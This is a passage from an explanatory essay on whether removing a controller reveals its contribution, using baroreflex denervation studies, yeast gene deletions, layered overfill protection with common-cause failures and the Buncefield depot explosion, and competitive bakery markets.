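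In the competitive version, each mouse wants to reach the cheese first, so it is no longer reasonable to treat the other's behaviour as fixed. A mouse that sees its rival turn away from the cheese needs to know whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

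## Does removal reveal a controller? Evidence from blood pressure and gene deletion

The examples so far have assumed thermostats with reliable standbys. Backups in living things are messier. Biologists test them by cutting nerves or deleting genes, and often find that removing a part changes surprisingly little. Something else may have done the part's job, but the investigators may also have measured an outcome that the part hardly affects, or tested it under conditions so easy that it had little to do. If poor measurements and easy conditions fully explain these results, a better removal test will find the controller, and the thermostat with a perfect standby has little relevance to biology.

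### Fast and slow control of blood pressure

The baroreflex is the body's fast control of blood pressure. When pressure rises, it stretches nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the carotid arteries in the neck, making them fire more. The brainstem then slows the heart and relaxes the small arteries, which lowers the pressure. Falling pressure has the opposite effect. *Barosensory vessel mechanics and the vascular sympathetic baroreflex* treats the heart and the small arteries as two pathways, each able to regulate pressure to some extent without the other. *Analytic and Integrative Framework for Understanding Human Sympathetic Arterial Baroreflex Function* points out that without the reflex, an everyday act like standing up would reduce blood flow to the brain and might make a person faint.

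The kidneys work more slowly. When pressure is high, they excrete more salt and water, which reduces blood volume and lowers the pressure. When it is low, they release renin, an enzyme that leads to the production of angiotensin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and makes the kidneys retain salt. The physiologist Arthur Guyton argued that the kidneys determine the long-term level of blood pressure. In his account, pressure settles where the kidneys excrete as much salt and water as the animal takes in, so they eventually reverse a rise that has some other cause.

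The reflex has no single fixed target. Pressure rises during exercise and stress, and *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors* argues that the reflex keeps working at these times, but around a higher pressure. Until about 1980, physiologists generally believed that something overrode the reflex or switched it off. Because the target moves, swings over a whole day are a poor measure of how well the reflex works. A fairer measure is how steady the pressure stays over a few minutes while the animal's activity doesn't change.

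### Seven months without the reflex

In *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats* (2019), Radaelli, Mancia and colleagues cut the nerves from both sets of pressure sensors in ten rats and compared them with 33 intact rats. They recorded blood pressure inside an artery three days after the operation, and again after seven months in seven of the ten.

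At seven months, the average pressure was 87 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) in the denervated rats and 95 in the controls, a difference that was not significant. But the variance, which measures how widely the pressure swings around its average, was 64 mmHg² in the denervated rats and 12 in the controls. The standard deviations were therefore about 8 mmHg and 3.4 mmHg.

Average blood pressure had been above normal three days after the operation, at 103 mmHg, and then came down. The variance was already 59 in the rats recorded after one day, and it never recovered. So something compensated for the loss of the reflex's effect on the average, but not for the loss of its effect on steadiness.

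Most of the extra variation came from slow swings lasting 20 to 100 seconds, which were almost 13 times as powerful as in the controls. Swings lasting about two to four seconds were no stronger than normal, so an investigator who measured variability only at that timescale would have missed the effect.

The result for variance is much stronger than that for the average. The study had only seven denervated rats, and their individual averages differed a good deal, so it could easily have missed a true difference of 10 mmHg in average pressure. The controls were also about six months younger, although Radaelli and colleagues cite evidence that neither average pressure nor its variability changes much with age in rats.

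Cowley, Liard and Guyton reported this pattern in dogs in 1973, in what *Baroreflex contribution to blood pressure and heart rate oscillations* describes as the pioneering study. Several days after denervation, the dogs' average blood pressure was only slightly raised, but their pressure swung dramatically when they moved or changed posture. The conclusion at the time was that the reflex buffers fast changes and has no influence on the long-term level.

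According to *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure*, people originally used the unchanged average to argue that the nervous system plays no role in setting long-term pressure. Removing one reflex doesn't show that, because signals along the kidneys' own nerves can make the kidneys retain salt and water and so raise the pressure for a long time.

It is still unclear what brings average blood pressure back. Radaelli and colleagues suggest that the brain centres that normally receive the baroreflex's signals may adapt, or that pressure sensors in the heart and lungs may take over. Those sensors send their signals through the vagus nerves, so researchers could test the second explanation by cutting these nerves in cats that had already lost the baroreflex. Pressure did not rise, which counts against that explanation.

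The baroreceptor reflex may still affect long-term pressure, even though removing it leaves the average unchanged. *A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* aims to explain why continuously stimulating the reflex keeps average pressure down for long periods. In *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model*, Tsyrlin, Galagudza and colleagues (2013) narrowed one kidney's artery in rats, which causes lasting high blood pressure, and followed them for eight weeks. They concluded that the reflex works against the long-term rise. Thrasher (2005) wrote in *Baroreceptors, baroreceptor unloading, and the long-term control of blood pressure* that physiologists had argued about the reflex's long-term role for more than 75 years.

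### Heat and a treadmill

A rat resting in a cage at a comfortable temperature needs little from its baroreflex. In *Physical Exercise Performance in Temperate and Warm Environments*, Pires, Wanner and colleagues (2013) studied rats under more demanding conditions. They compared denervated rats with sham-operated rats, in which surgeons had exposed the same nerves without cutting them.

At rest the two groups had almost identical average pressures, but after an hour at 35 °C the average had risen to 162 mmHg in the denervated rats and 128 mmHg in the sham group. On a treadmill at a steady 18 metres a minute, the denervated rats lasted 29 minutes and the sham group 66. When the speed increased every two minutes, the denervated rats reached 25 metres a minute, down from 31 before surgery, while the sham group reached 30 both before and after.

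| Measurement | Reflex intact | Nerves cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pressure at rest (Radaelli and colleagues) | 95 mmHg | 87 mmHg |
| Variance at rest (Radaelli and colleagues) | 12 mmHg² | 64 mmHg² |
| Average pressure at rest (Pires and colleagues) | 113 mmHg | 112 mmHg |
| Standard deviation over an hour's rest (Pires and colleagues) | 5 mmHg | 15 mmHg |
| Average pressure after an hour at 35 °C (Pires and colleagues) | 128 mmHg | 162 mmHg |
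| Running time at 25 °C (Pires and colleagues) | 66 minutes | 29 minutes |

To compare this with the room, suppose the target is to stay within 10 mmHg of the average, and that pressure follows a bell curve. The bell curve is only a rough assumption, since denervated rats have sudden drops in pressure. The pressure is then in the band about 95% of the time with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, and about half the time with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The operation that changed the resting average by 1 mmHg therefore cut the rats' time in the band by nearly half.

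Harder conditions did not always widen the gap. Heat narrowed the relative difference in running time between denervated and sham rats, although Pires and colleagues had expected it to make the loss of the reflex matter more. Because the heat exhausted both groups early, the denervated rats ran for 61% as long as the sham group at 35 °C, compared with 44% at 25 °C.

Losing the ability to sense low oxygen could also explain the running times. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the surgery destroys the nearby sensors that detect low oxygen, and a rat without them might tire sooner even if its blood pressure were steady.

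A more direct test is to disturb the pressure itself. In *The role of arterial baroreceptors in the regulation of arterial pressure*, McRitchie, Vatner and colleagues injected conscious dogs with drugs that raise or lower blood pressure. The peak change in pressure was two to four times as large in dogs whose baroreceptor nerves had been cut as in intact dogs. If we treat cutting the nerves as freezing the reflex, the reflex scores 1 to 2 bits on the causal-network measure, compared with 6.64 bits for the imaginary thermostat with a gain of 99.

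### A pressure sensor inside the skull

Besides the kidneys, a sensor in the brain also helps control blood pressure, responding when the brain's own blood supply is threatened. That supply depends on the arterial pressure minus the pressure inside the skull. In *On the regulation of arterial blood pressure by an intracranial baroreceptor mechanism*, Wittenberg, McBryde and colleagues (2025) raised the pressure inside the skulls of anaesthetised rats by 10 mmHg, and arterial pressure rose by about 30 mmHg to compensate.

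They also infused a drug that reduced the rats' average arterial pressure from 86 to 45 mmHg. With the arterial sensors working, activity in the nerves to the kidneys rose by 46%, part of the normal response to low pressure. After the researchers blocked the signals from those sensors, a similar fall in pressure still raised nerve activity by 38%. The difference was not significant, so an investigator who recorded only this nerve response might conclude that the arterial sensors contributed nothing.

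This comparison included only six rats, and their responses varied widely. The drug may also have acted directly on the brain's blood vessels, and the sensory nerves from the kidneys were still intact. Wittenberg and colleagues say this experiment is not conclusive by itself. But it fits their finding that the brain can raise blood pressure without the arterial sensors.

The brain's sensor only partly duplicates the arterial ones. Both seem to respond to a fall in arterial pressure, but only the brain's sensor detects a rise in pressure inside the skull. When that happens, it raises arterial pressure, and the baroreflex limits the increase. With the arterial nerves cut on one side, the 10 mmHg rise inside the skull increased arterial pressure by 28 mmHg. With both sides disabled, the baroreflex could no longer limit the increase, which reached 44 mmHg.

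The brain's sensor is also slow. Arterial pressure began to respond about 22 seconds after the pressure in the skull rose. This delay may help explain why denervated rats still have such unsteady blood pressure. If so, this is overlapping redundancy, and the arterial reflex has no good backup for disturbances that last only a few seconds.

### Deleting yeast genes one at a time

Gene deletion is the largest trial of removal as a method, and biologists have taken it furthest in baker's yeast. Genes are not controllers in the sense used here, because most of them don't sense anything, and normal growth is not a target that each gene acts to maintain.

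*Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) describes how a group of laboratories deleted each yeast gene in a separate strain. The cells survived the loss of any one of about 5,000 genes, and only about 1,000 genes were essential. About 80% of the surviving strains grew almost as well as normal yeast, losing less than 5% of their fitness.

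Deleting most yeast genes has little effect on growth, but when researchers stained the cells and examined their internal skeleton, membrane and nucleus, about half of the deletion strains showed some abnormality. As with the rats' blood pressure, the overall result stayed normal while the way the cells achieved it changed.

Testing deletion strains under more conditions reveals effects for more genes. Hillenmeyer and colleagues found that 97% of yeast genes were necessary for optimal growth under at least one condition, according to *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* (Dikicioglu, Pir and Oliver, 2013). *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) later combined the results of about 14,500 screens, each of which tested a large collection of deletion strains for one trait in one environment. For virtually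 every gene, deletion had a strong effect in at least one screen, defined as a result more than three standard deviations from that of the typical strain.

Having at least one strong effect is weak evidence that a gene matters. If the results followed a bell curve, chance alone would put a strain beyond three standard deviations in about 0.27% of screens, or about 39 times for a strain tested in all 14,500. The median gene had a strong effect in 0.6% of screens, about twice the chance rate.

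Many of the effects are real, though. Turco and colleagues compared eight screens for strains that grow poorly on glycerol. On average, 71% of the strains each screen identified appeared in at least five of the eight. The more cautious conclusion is that removal can reveal what many genes do, but an investigator who picked one screen at random would usually find nothing.

The genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid, show why the effect of deleting a gene depends on conditions. Yeast can make tryptophan or take it up from its surroundings, so a strain that can't make it will still grow if there is plenty nearby. In the cold or under high pressure, the cell produces less of the main protein that imports tryptophan, so the strain fails to grow. These strains are also sensitive to 1,138 compounds, which Turco and colleagues think interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan.

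Cold is a harder condition here because it disables the backup. The experimenter deleted one source of tryptophan and the low temperature cut off the other, so both were removed together. This method works only if the experimenter happens to find a condition that affects the backup. Genes that were exact duplicates would stay hidden, like the two identical robots.

### Deleting two genes at once

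Joint removal can be done directly by making strains with two mutations. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes a database of results from about 23 million such yeast strains. This is more than the roughly 18 million possible pairs of yeast genes because the strains included several mutant versions of some genes.

To test whether two genes interact, researchers compare the double mutant's fitness with the fitness expected if the two mutations acted independently. If one mutation reduces fitness to 0.9 and the other to 0.8, the expected fitness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the double mutant is less fit than expected, the genes have a negative interaction. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which each mutation does little harm alone but the two together kill the cell.

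The room with two thermostats would count as an extreme negative interaction. The probability of a warm room is 0.99 without the main thermostat and 1 without the standby, so the predicted probability without either is 0.99, but the actual probability is about 0.001.

The screens found about 550,000 negative interactions. Yeung and colleagues contrast this with the roughly 1,000 genes whose loss alone is severe, and take the difference as proof of widespread genetic buffering. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the negative interactions include strains only somewhat sicker than expected. Still, single deletions clearly miss a great many weaknesses.

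A negative interaction between two genes doesn't prove that one backs up the other. Usaj and colleagues note that these interactions tend to connect genes that affect the same essential process, and two mutations can each weaken a process even if neither gene can replace the other.

There were also about 350,000 positive interactions, in which the double mutant did better than predicted. Some of these occur between genes for parts of the same non-essential protein complex. Losing one part stops the complex from working, so losing another does no further harm. Similarly, removing a thermostat has no effect if its wire has already been cut, because the thermostat had already stopped working.

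Deleting genes in pairs can also miss interactions. Yeung and colleagues describe work on 16 related genes for proteins that move substances across membranes, in which some interactions appeared only when several genes were missing. Testing every set of three among 6,000 genes would take about 36 billion strains.

### When removal triggers the replacement

The backups described so far existed before the removal, but sometimes the removal itself creates one. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reviews cases in which an organism responds to a damaged gene by increasing the activity of related genes.

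Researchers noticed the problem because two methods of removal gave different results. A knockout changes the DNA so that the gene no longer works. A knockdown reduces the gene's product without changing the gene, for instance with a molecule that blocks the RNA copy the cell uses to make a protein. In zebrafish, knocking down the gene *egfl7* causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but most fish with the gene knocked out have no obvious defects.

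One explanation is that related proteins compensated for the lost gene. The knockout fish made more of some of these proteins, the Emilins, and the knockdown fish did not. The other is an off-target effect, in which the knockdown molecule caused damage by acting on something besides *egfl7*.

There is a neat test. Researchers gave the knockdown molecule to fish in which the gene was already knocked out. These fish had no working *egfl7* left to block, so any severe defects would have to be off-target. The fish had minor defects or none, which supports compensation. (The test does assume that the extra Emilins wouldn't also protect the fish against off-target damage.)

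A healthy knockout may mean that the animal compensated for the lost gene, or that the gene wasn't necessary in the first place. Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, describe an apparent example of the second case in two fruit fly genes, *Wallflower* and *Pinkman*. Knockdowns had harmful effects, but flies with either gene knocked out were viable and fertile. Scanlan and Robin concluded that the harm probably came from off-target effects or other artefacts.

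A disagreement between the methods isn't enough to establish compensation. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten genes for which knockouts had milder effects than knockdowns, but name a proposed replacement for only two. Stronger evidence comes from removing the replacement too. Mice have three closely related *Cyclin D* genes, which help control cell division. When researchers knocked out two of them, activity of the third increased, and the mice had problems only in tissues where it did not.

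Losing the protein sometimes triggers compensation through an ordinary feedback loop. For example, the protein RPL22 normally suppresses a related gene, so when RPL22 is lost, that gene becomes more active and compensates. In other cases, the trigger seems to be the damaged DNA or the faulty RNA made from it. Mouse cells without a working β-actin gene increased the activity of another actin gene, and the increase persisted even after researchers restored β-actin.

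A backup thermostat that worked like this would switch on when the main one broke, whatever the temperature of the room. It would help keep the room warm, but it would not control the temperature, because it would be responding to the damage. So finding that something replaced a missing part doesn't show that the replacement controls the same target.

Removing a gene quickly can also have a different effect from lacking it throughout development. Resting mouse cells that lose the *Rb1* gene late can start dividing again, but cells from mice that never had the gene can't, at least partly because they have more of a related protein, p107.

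### What would separate the four views

Defenders of the first view can point out that the baroreflex makes a large difference, and that the removal test detects it when experimenters record how steady the pressure is or test the rats in the heat. But the defenders need a reason for choosing these outcomes, or they could keep trying measurements until one showed a difference. The best reason is that the reflex responds within seconds, so its loss should affect fast changes most. That reason depends on how the reflex responds, which is what the fourth view considers important.

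The second view fits the yeast evidence well. Most single deletions have little effect because the cell as a whole can tolerate them, and double deletions reveal combinations it can't. In the rat experiments, heat and the treadmill are the disturbances, corresponding to the longer list in the valley with the robot.

Evidence for the third and fourth views can come from animals that still have the reflex. Radaelli and colleagues could estimate the reflex's strength from natural fluctuations alone in 31 of the 33 control rats. On average, the gap between heartbeats lengthened by about 2.3 milliseconds for each extra 1 mmHg of pressure. Pires and colleagues used a drug to raise the pressure instead. A rise of 36 mmHg slowed the heart by 92 beats a minute in sham-operated rats, but a rise of 41 mmHg slowed it by only 5 beats a minute in denervated rats.

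To show that a controller is working, an investigator has to check that its response opposes the disturbance, not only that the two are linked. Seven months after denervation, the rats' slow swings in heart rate and pressure were still closely linked, but the heart beat fastest when the pressure was highest, which is the opposite of what the reflex does.

None of these experiments fully tests the four views, because nothing replaced the baroreflex in keeping the pressure steady. Researchers could fit rats with an electronic standby that measures arterial pressure and takes over only when the reflex fails. They would adjust it until denervated rats matched intact ones in average pressure, variance and running time, and then compare four groups of rats, with and without the reflex and with and without the standby.

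If the standby worked, cutting the nerves would make no difference in the rats that had one, so on the first view their reflex would be doing nothing. On the second view, the reflex and the standby would be parts of one robust system, and the group with neither would provide the evidence of what they do together. On the third view, a record showing that the standby had stayed off would be enough to credit the reflex with keeping the pressure steady.

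The fourth view predicts that an intact reflex should respond to a pressure-raising drug just as strongly whether or not there is a standby. If the reflex weakened over several months with a standby in place, the prediction would be wrong, and the standby would have changed the controller without ever switching on.

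## How small a difference counts? Layered safety systems

Cutting the baroreflex nerves made differences that researchers could measure in a few dozen rats. Safety engineers often have to judge much smaller differences. They protect a plant with several layers, each able to prevent an accident if the others fail, and need to know how much one layer contributes when it has good backups. Their answer depends heavily on whether they subtract probabilities or divide them.

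Suppose a fuel tank has two layers of protection against overfilling, each a controller that senses the fuel level and stops the flow in time. Each layer fails one in every 100 times it is needed, the failures are independent, and the tank overflows only if both fail.

| Layers in place | Probability of success | Probability of overflow | Bits of failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 13.3 |
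| One | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Losing one layer lowers the probability of success by 0.0099, or just under one percentage point, but makes an overflow 100 times as likely.

### Subtracting and dividing

Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure based on subtraction in 1969. *Importance of Basic Events*, by Haugen and Rausand, defines a part's Birnbaum importance as the probability of an accident when the part has failed minus the probability when it works. This equals the drop in the probability of success when the part fails. For either layer, it is 0.01 − 0 = 0.01.

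The removal test gives a slightly smaller value, 0.0099, because it starts from a layer that works only 99 times in 100. A part's counterfactual impact is its Birnbaum importance multiplied by the probability that it works. If a painted box that did nothing replaced one layer, that position would still have a Birnbaum importance of 0.01, but removing the box would change nothing. Haugen and Rausand note that Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the system, and that this may be seen as a weakness.

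Risk achievement worth is the probability of an accident without the part divided by the current probability. Here it is 0.01/0.0001, or 100, and for the painted box it is 1.

The last column of the table gives the same ratio in bits, where each bit halves the probability of an overflow. Removing one layer loses 6.6 bits. Earlier sections measured bits of optimization by how improbable success would have been without the optimizer, and on that scale the same layer contributes only 0.0145 bits.

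When layers are independent, a layer's risk achievement worth is one divided by its own probability of failure, however many other layers there are. If we add a third layer that also fails once in 100 times, removing one of the three lowers the probability of success by only 0.000099, but it still makes an overflow 100 times as likely. A layer's Birnbaum importance depends only on the other layers. In bits, each layer contributes 6.6, and the contributions add up.

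This seems to answer the complaint that a controller's score should not depend on its backup, but it does not work if the backup is perfect. An overflow is then impossible with or without the main controller, so the ratio is 0/0.

### Which scale suits which decision

The difference in failure probability is the right measure for deciding how much to pay for a layer, because we can multiply it by the harm a failure would cause. If the tank needs its protection once a year and an overflow would cost £50 million, the expected loss is £5,000 a year with both layers and £500,000 with one, so the second layer is worth up to £495,000 a year. If the tank held rainwater and an overflow cost £100, the second layer would be worth only 99p a year, even though it would still reduce the expected loss by a factor of 100.

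The ratio is more useful for keeping risk at a level someone has already accepted. If the tank is equally likely to need a layer at any hour, the hundredfold increase adds about 6% to the year's risk when that layer is out of service for five hours, and nearly two ordinary years' worth of risk when it is out for a week. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) therefore recommends risk achievement worth for setting maintenance priorities.

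To choose improvements, they recommend a different ratio, risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the part never failed. A part can be very important to maintain but offer little scope for improvement. Making one layer perfect would lower the probability of an overflow by only 0.0001, because so little risk is left to remove.

A large ratio doesn't show that a risk is large, and any cut-off is a matter of judgement. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the US nuclear regulator, describes a scheme that classes a part as highly significant if its ratio is above 100, or above 2 if the part also contributes a certain share of the risk. Other schemes used other numbers. The committee preferred to base decisions on the actual change in accident frequency, where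 analysts can calculate it. It also warned that parts which are insignificant one at a time may be significant as a group, which is a reason to consider removing them together.

### Failures that strike both layers

The figure of 100 holds only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail for a shared reason, such as bad maintenance or a design flaw. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explains that they can defeat the redundancy designers rely on.

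The simplest calculation assumes that a fixed fraction of each part's failures, called beta, strikes every part in the group. Suppose beta is a tenth. Each layer still fails once in 100 times, but a probability of 0.001 now belongs to shared failures and 0.009 to separate ones. The probability that both layers fail is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081.

This is nearly 11 times the figure for independent layers. Removing one layer leaves another that fails once in 100 times, so the ratio falls to 0.01/0.001081, or about 9. In bits, the pair now provides 9.9, and removing either layer loses only 3.2. The separate losses no longer add up to the joint loss, so the removal test understates the layers' combined effect on this scale too.

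Adding more identical layers hardly helps. A third layer would lower the probability of an overflow from 0.001081 to about 0.001001, and no number of layers could bring it below 0.001.

When layers can fail from a shared cause, finding that one has failed raises the probability of an overflow more than deliberately removing it does. If an engineer removes one layer for cleaning, the other still fails once in 100 times, which makes an overflow about 9 times as likely. But if the engineer finds that one layer has failed, the same cause may have disabled the other. The probability that the other has failed is then 0.001081/0.01, or about 11%, which makes an overflow 100 times as likely.

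The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) works through a real example with three emergency diesel generators, any one of which would be enough. The middle column below gives its figures for failures that involve a shared cause, and the last column adds the chance that the generators fail separately.

| Condition of one generator | Probability of losing all three, shared causes | Probability of losing all three, any cause |
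| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for use | 0.000105 | 0.00012 |
| Out for maintenance | 0.000248 | 0.00095 |
| Found failed | 0.00391 | 0.0046 |

Taking one generator out for maintenance makes a total loss about 8 times as likely, while finding one failed makes it about 37 times as likely. A removal test is like the maintenance case. Comparing records of days with and without a failed generator would overestimate one generator's contribution, because some of the failures would have had a cause shared with the other generators.

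The NRC rejects, as general rules, two arguments that plant operators have often used to claim that a particular failure could not have spread: that the other parts passed a test afterwards, and that they contained different components. A raised risk of a shared failure is usually still small, so the other parts would probably pass anyway, as they would 89% of the time in the tank example. The shared cause may also be a poor maintenance programme, which can damage different components in different ways.

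Using different designs is only a partial defence. In 1998 the packing (the seal around a pump's shaft) failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Separating parts seems to help more. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about a tenth involved similar parts in different reactor units.

### Standbys that fail unnoticed

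When a main controller breaks, someone usually notices because the tank overfills or the room gets cold. A standby can stay broken for years without anyone noticing, and the better the main controller works, the fewer chances there are to discover the fault.

The NRC's rules for estimating risk after a failure allow for this. If a standby component failed at an unknown time since it last worked, for instance through gradual wear, analysts count it as failed for half that period plus the repair time. If it probably broke at the end of its last run, they count the whole period. For a pump that normally runs all the time, they count only 24 hours.

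In the room with two thermostats, an undetected failure of the standby can greatly increase the main thermostat's counterfactual impact, which is 0.01 when the standby works. Suppose the standby has a 1 in 20 chance each year of breaking permanently and silently. If the landlord tests it every year and replaces it when necessary, it is broken about 2.5% of the time, and the main thermostat's average impact is about 0.035. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance that it is broken by then is about 40%, and the main thermostat's impact is about 0.4. An analysis that used the reliability stated on the standby's packaging would still put the main thermostat's impact at 0.01.

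### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators who investigated (the Competent Authority), describes what had happened to each of the tank's layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Condition that night |
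| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank gauge | Show the rising level on a control-room screen | Stuck at 03:05 |
| Three alarms at successive levels | Warn the supervisors to act | Silent, because they took their readings from the gauge |
| Independent high-level switch | Close the pipeline valves automatically and sound a final alarm | Inoperable |
| Stop button on the screen | Let a supervisor close the valves on the tanks | Never connected |

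A stuck gauge disabled all three alarms, so they did not act as separate layers. The supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, so nothing prompted them to look more closely. The gauge's display for Tank 912 was also at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. Petrol kept arriving for another two and a half hours, and at 05:37 it began to spill from the vents in the tank's roof.

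The switch should have stopped the flow before then. Its test lever had to stay horizontal for the switch to work. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit as though the tank were full. Lowering it disabled the switch, and a padlock was supposed to prevent that. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to stop tampering and did not fit it. After each test they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

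So the test meant to reveal hidden failures could cause one. It also bypassed the part of the switch that touched the tank's floating lid. A successful test showed that the alarm circuit worked with the lever up, but not that the switch would work an hour later.

The gauge had given plenty of warning, sticking 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, or about once a week. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes the contractor came out. Nobody established why it kept sticking. The site's defect log omitted these failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable.

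The same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. A designer could still reasonably have called the two devices independent, since they worked by different mechanisms. Before the new switch arrived in July 2004, Tank 912 had operated for about three months with a switch that people knew was not working. Another busy petrol tank had gone without one for at least nine months. The Competent Authority points out that faults in each device left the site more dependent on the other.

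The board that investigated the Buncefield disaster recommended that overfill protection be automatic and independent, so that it would not rely on someone responding to an alarm. According to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*, the board also favoured sensors designed to fail safe over simple switches. Such a sensor stops the flow when it breaks, so the fault is soon noticed.

### How much the gauge mattered

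Suppose the gauge with its alarms and the switch each fail independently once in 100 times. If the switch is enabled, removing the gauge lowers the probability of success by 0.0099. If the switch is disabled because someone left its lever down, removing the gauge lowers it by 0.99. In both cases, removing the gauge makes failure 100 times as likely.

This is awkward for the first view, that optimization is the difference an optimizer makes, because its defenders have to say which difference they mean. If they use the ratio, they can avoid concluding that a well-backed-up controller does almost nothing. But the ratio would not have changed when the switch stopped working, and the depot's managers needed to know that the automatic shutdown was gone and that the tank now depended on the gauge and on supervisors responding to its alarms. The ordinary difference in probability would have shown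 them how much more the gauge mattered. This sensitivity to backups seemed odd when secretly cutting a standby's wire made the main thermostat matter more, but it is the reason for calculating the difference in safety work.

On the third view, the gauge was a cause of success whenever its alarm led a supervisor to stop the flow in time. This would hold whether or not the backup switch was working, so the gauge can be credited without knowing the switch's state. For the same reason, crediting the gauge would not have revealed that the switch had failed. The importance measures do not help this view much either, because engineers calculate them from probabilities of failure, not from records of which layer acted.

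The third view is much more useful after an accident. An overflow requires both layers to fail, so when both work, neither one's contribution is visible. Had the switch worked, the valves would have closed. Had the gauge kept reading, the supervisors would have had their alarms and probably stopped the flow. Each failure therefore passes the simple but-for test and gets the full responsibility score of 1, whereas an active layer with one working backup gets only 1/2 for a success. The Competent Authority likewise names the failure of both devices as the immediate cause.

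### Finding out what a layer contributes

Measuring a layer's contribution by counting overflows with and without it would take a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that a single layer fails less than once in 100 times, it takes about 300 trials without a failure, and for a pair that fails less than once in 10,000 times, it takes about 30,000.

A short run of harmless failures is weak evidence. If the gauge had stuck 14 times without an overflow, and each failure had fairly tested what happens without it, the chance of an overflow per failure could still have been almost one in five at the same level of confidence. The tests were probably not fair, because the tank may not have been close to full.

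Testing each layer separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together, but the results give the risk of joint failure only if the layers fail independently. The NRC therefore estimates the rate of shared failures from records pooled across many plants. For diesel generators in groups of three, its figures imply that roughly 11 in 1,000 failures while running involve exactly two generators and three or four involve all three. These pooled figures may not fit a particular site, especially one with unusually good or bad maintenance.

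A site can improve on them by recording how often each layer had to act and whether it did, when each standby last worked under realistic conditions, and what state the testers left it in. It can also check the other layers whenever it finds that one has failed. In the tank example, 30 such checks would find about three failures of the second layer if a tenth of failures were shared, and probably none if the layers were independent. At Buncefield, staff could have checked the lever on the switch each time the gauge stuck.

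## Do replacements count? Firms in competitive markets

Nobody sets up the backups in a market, unlike the layers of protection on a fuel tank, which an engineer can list because somebody installed each one. When a bakery closes, its rivals make up the lost supply because they want its customers, and a new bakery may open a year later because somebody noticed the queues. Whether the closure affected the town's bread supply depends on whether we count those other bakeries as part of the system and how long we wait before checking.

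A bakery is a controller, since its owner watches how fast the bread sells and adjusts how much to bake. But the owner's target is profit. The two thermostats had the same target, a warm room, whereas no bakery has a well-supplied town as its target, even if the bakeries together reliably keep the town supplied.

### A market where nobody would be missed

The economist Joseph Ostroy used this kind of replaceability to characterize perfect competition in *The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium* (1980). The condition is that everyone else could do just as well if any one participant left the market. Each participant takes out exactly what they add, so they leave no surplus for the others.

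Suppose a town has 100 households, and each wants one loaf a day and values it at £3. Six bakeries can each bake up to 25 loaves a day at a cost of £1 a loaf, including a normal wage for the owner. They could bake 150 loaves but can sell only 100, so they undercut one another until the price is £1. Each household then gains £2 a day, and the town gains £200.

| Who leaves | Loaves sold | Total gain per day | Loss to everyone who stays |
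| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100 | £200 | none |
| One bakery | 100 | £200 | £0 |
| One household | 99 | £198 | £0 |
| Three bakeries | 75 | £150 | £50 |
| All six bakeries | 0 | £0 | £200 |

Removing any one of the six bakeries leaves the total unchanged, but removing all six reduces it to zero. When a household leaves, the total falls only by the £2 that the household itself gained.

Customers would also lose nothing if a more efficient bakery closed. If one of the six has an oven that cuts its cost to 80p a loaf, and it sells 25 loaves a day at £1, it makes a daily profit of £5. Without it, the other five would sell the same 100 loaves at the same price. The town's total gain would fall by £5, all of which had gone to the owner. The bakery's counterfactual impact is therefore £5 a day on the owner's profit and zero on what the customers get.

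Each bakery owner bakes whatever amount earns the most at the going price. One bakery's closure makes so little difference because the other owners bake more to serve its customers. If they ignored those customers, the closure would leave people without bread. The small effect of losing one bakery therefore partly reflects how well the others respond.

The condition fails if the town has only four bakeries, which together can bake exactly 100 loaves. Losing one would now cost £50 a day. A bakery would take out everything it adds only if it earned that £50, which requires a price of £3 a loaf. Each household adds £2, and would take out all of it only if it paid £1. No price does both, so somebody's departure must hurt somebody else. Real markets usually fall between these two cases, and the condition comes closest to holding in large markets where each participant is small.

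Suppose one of the four bakeries closes, and 25 households go without bread until a new one opens 90 days later. The new bakery limits the loss but doesn't cancel it. At £50 a day, the loss over the whole period is £4,500, and using this total means we don't have to choose a day on which to measure the effect.

### America without railroads

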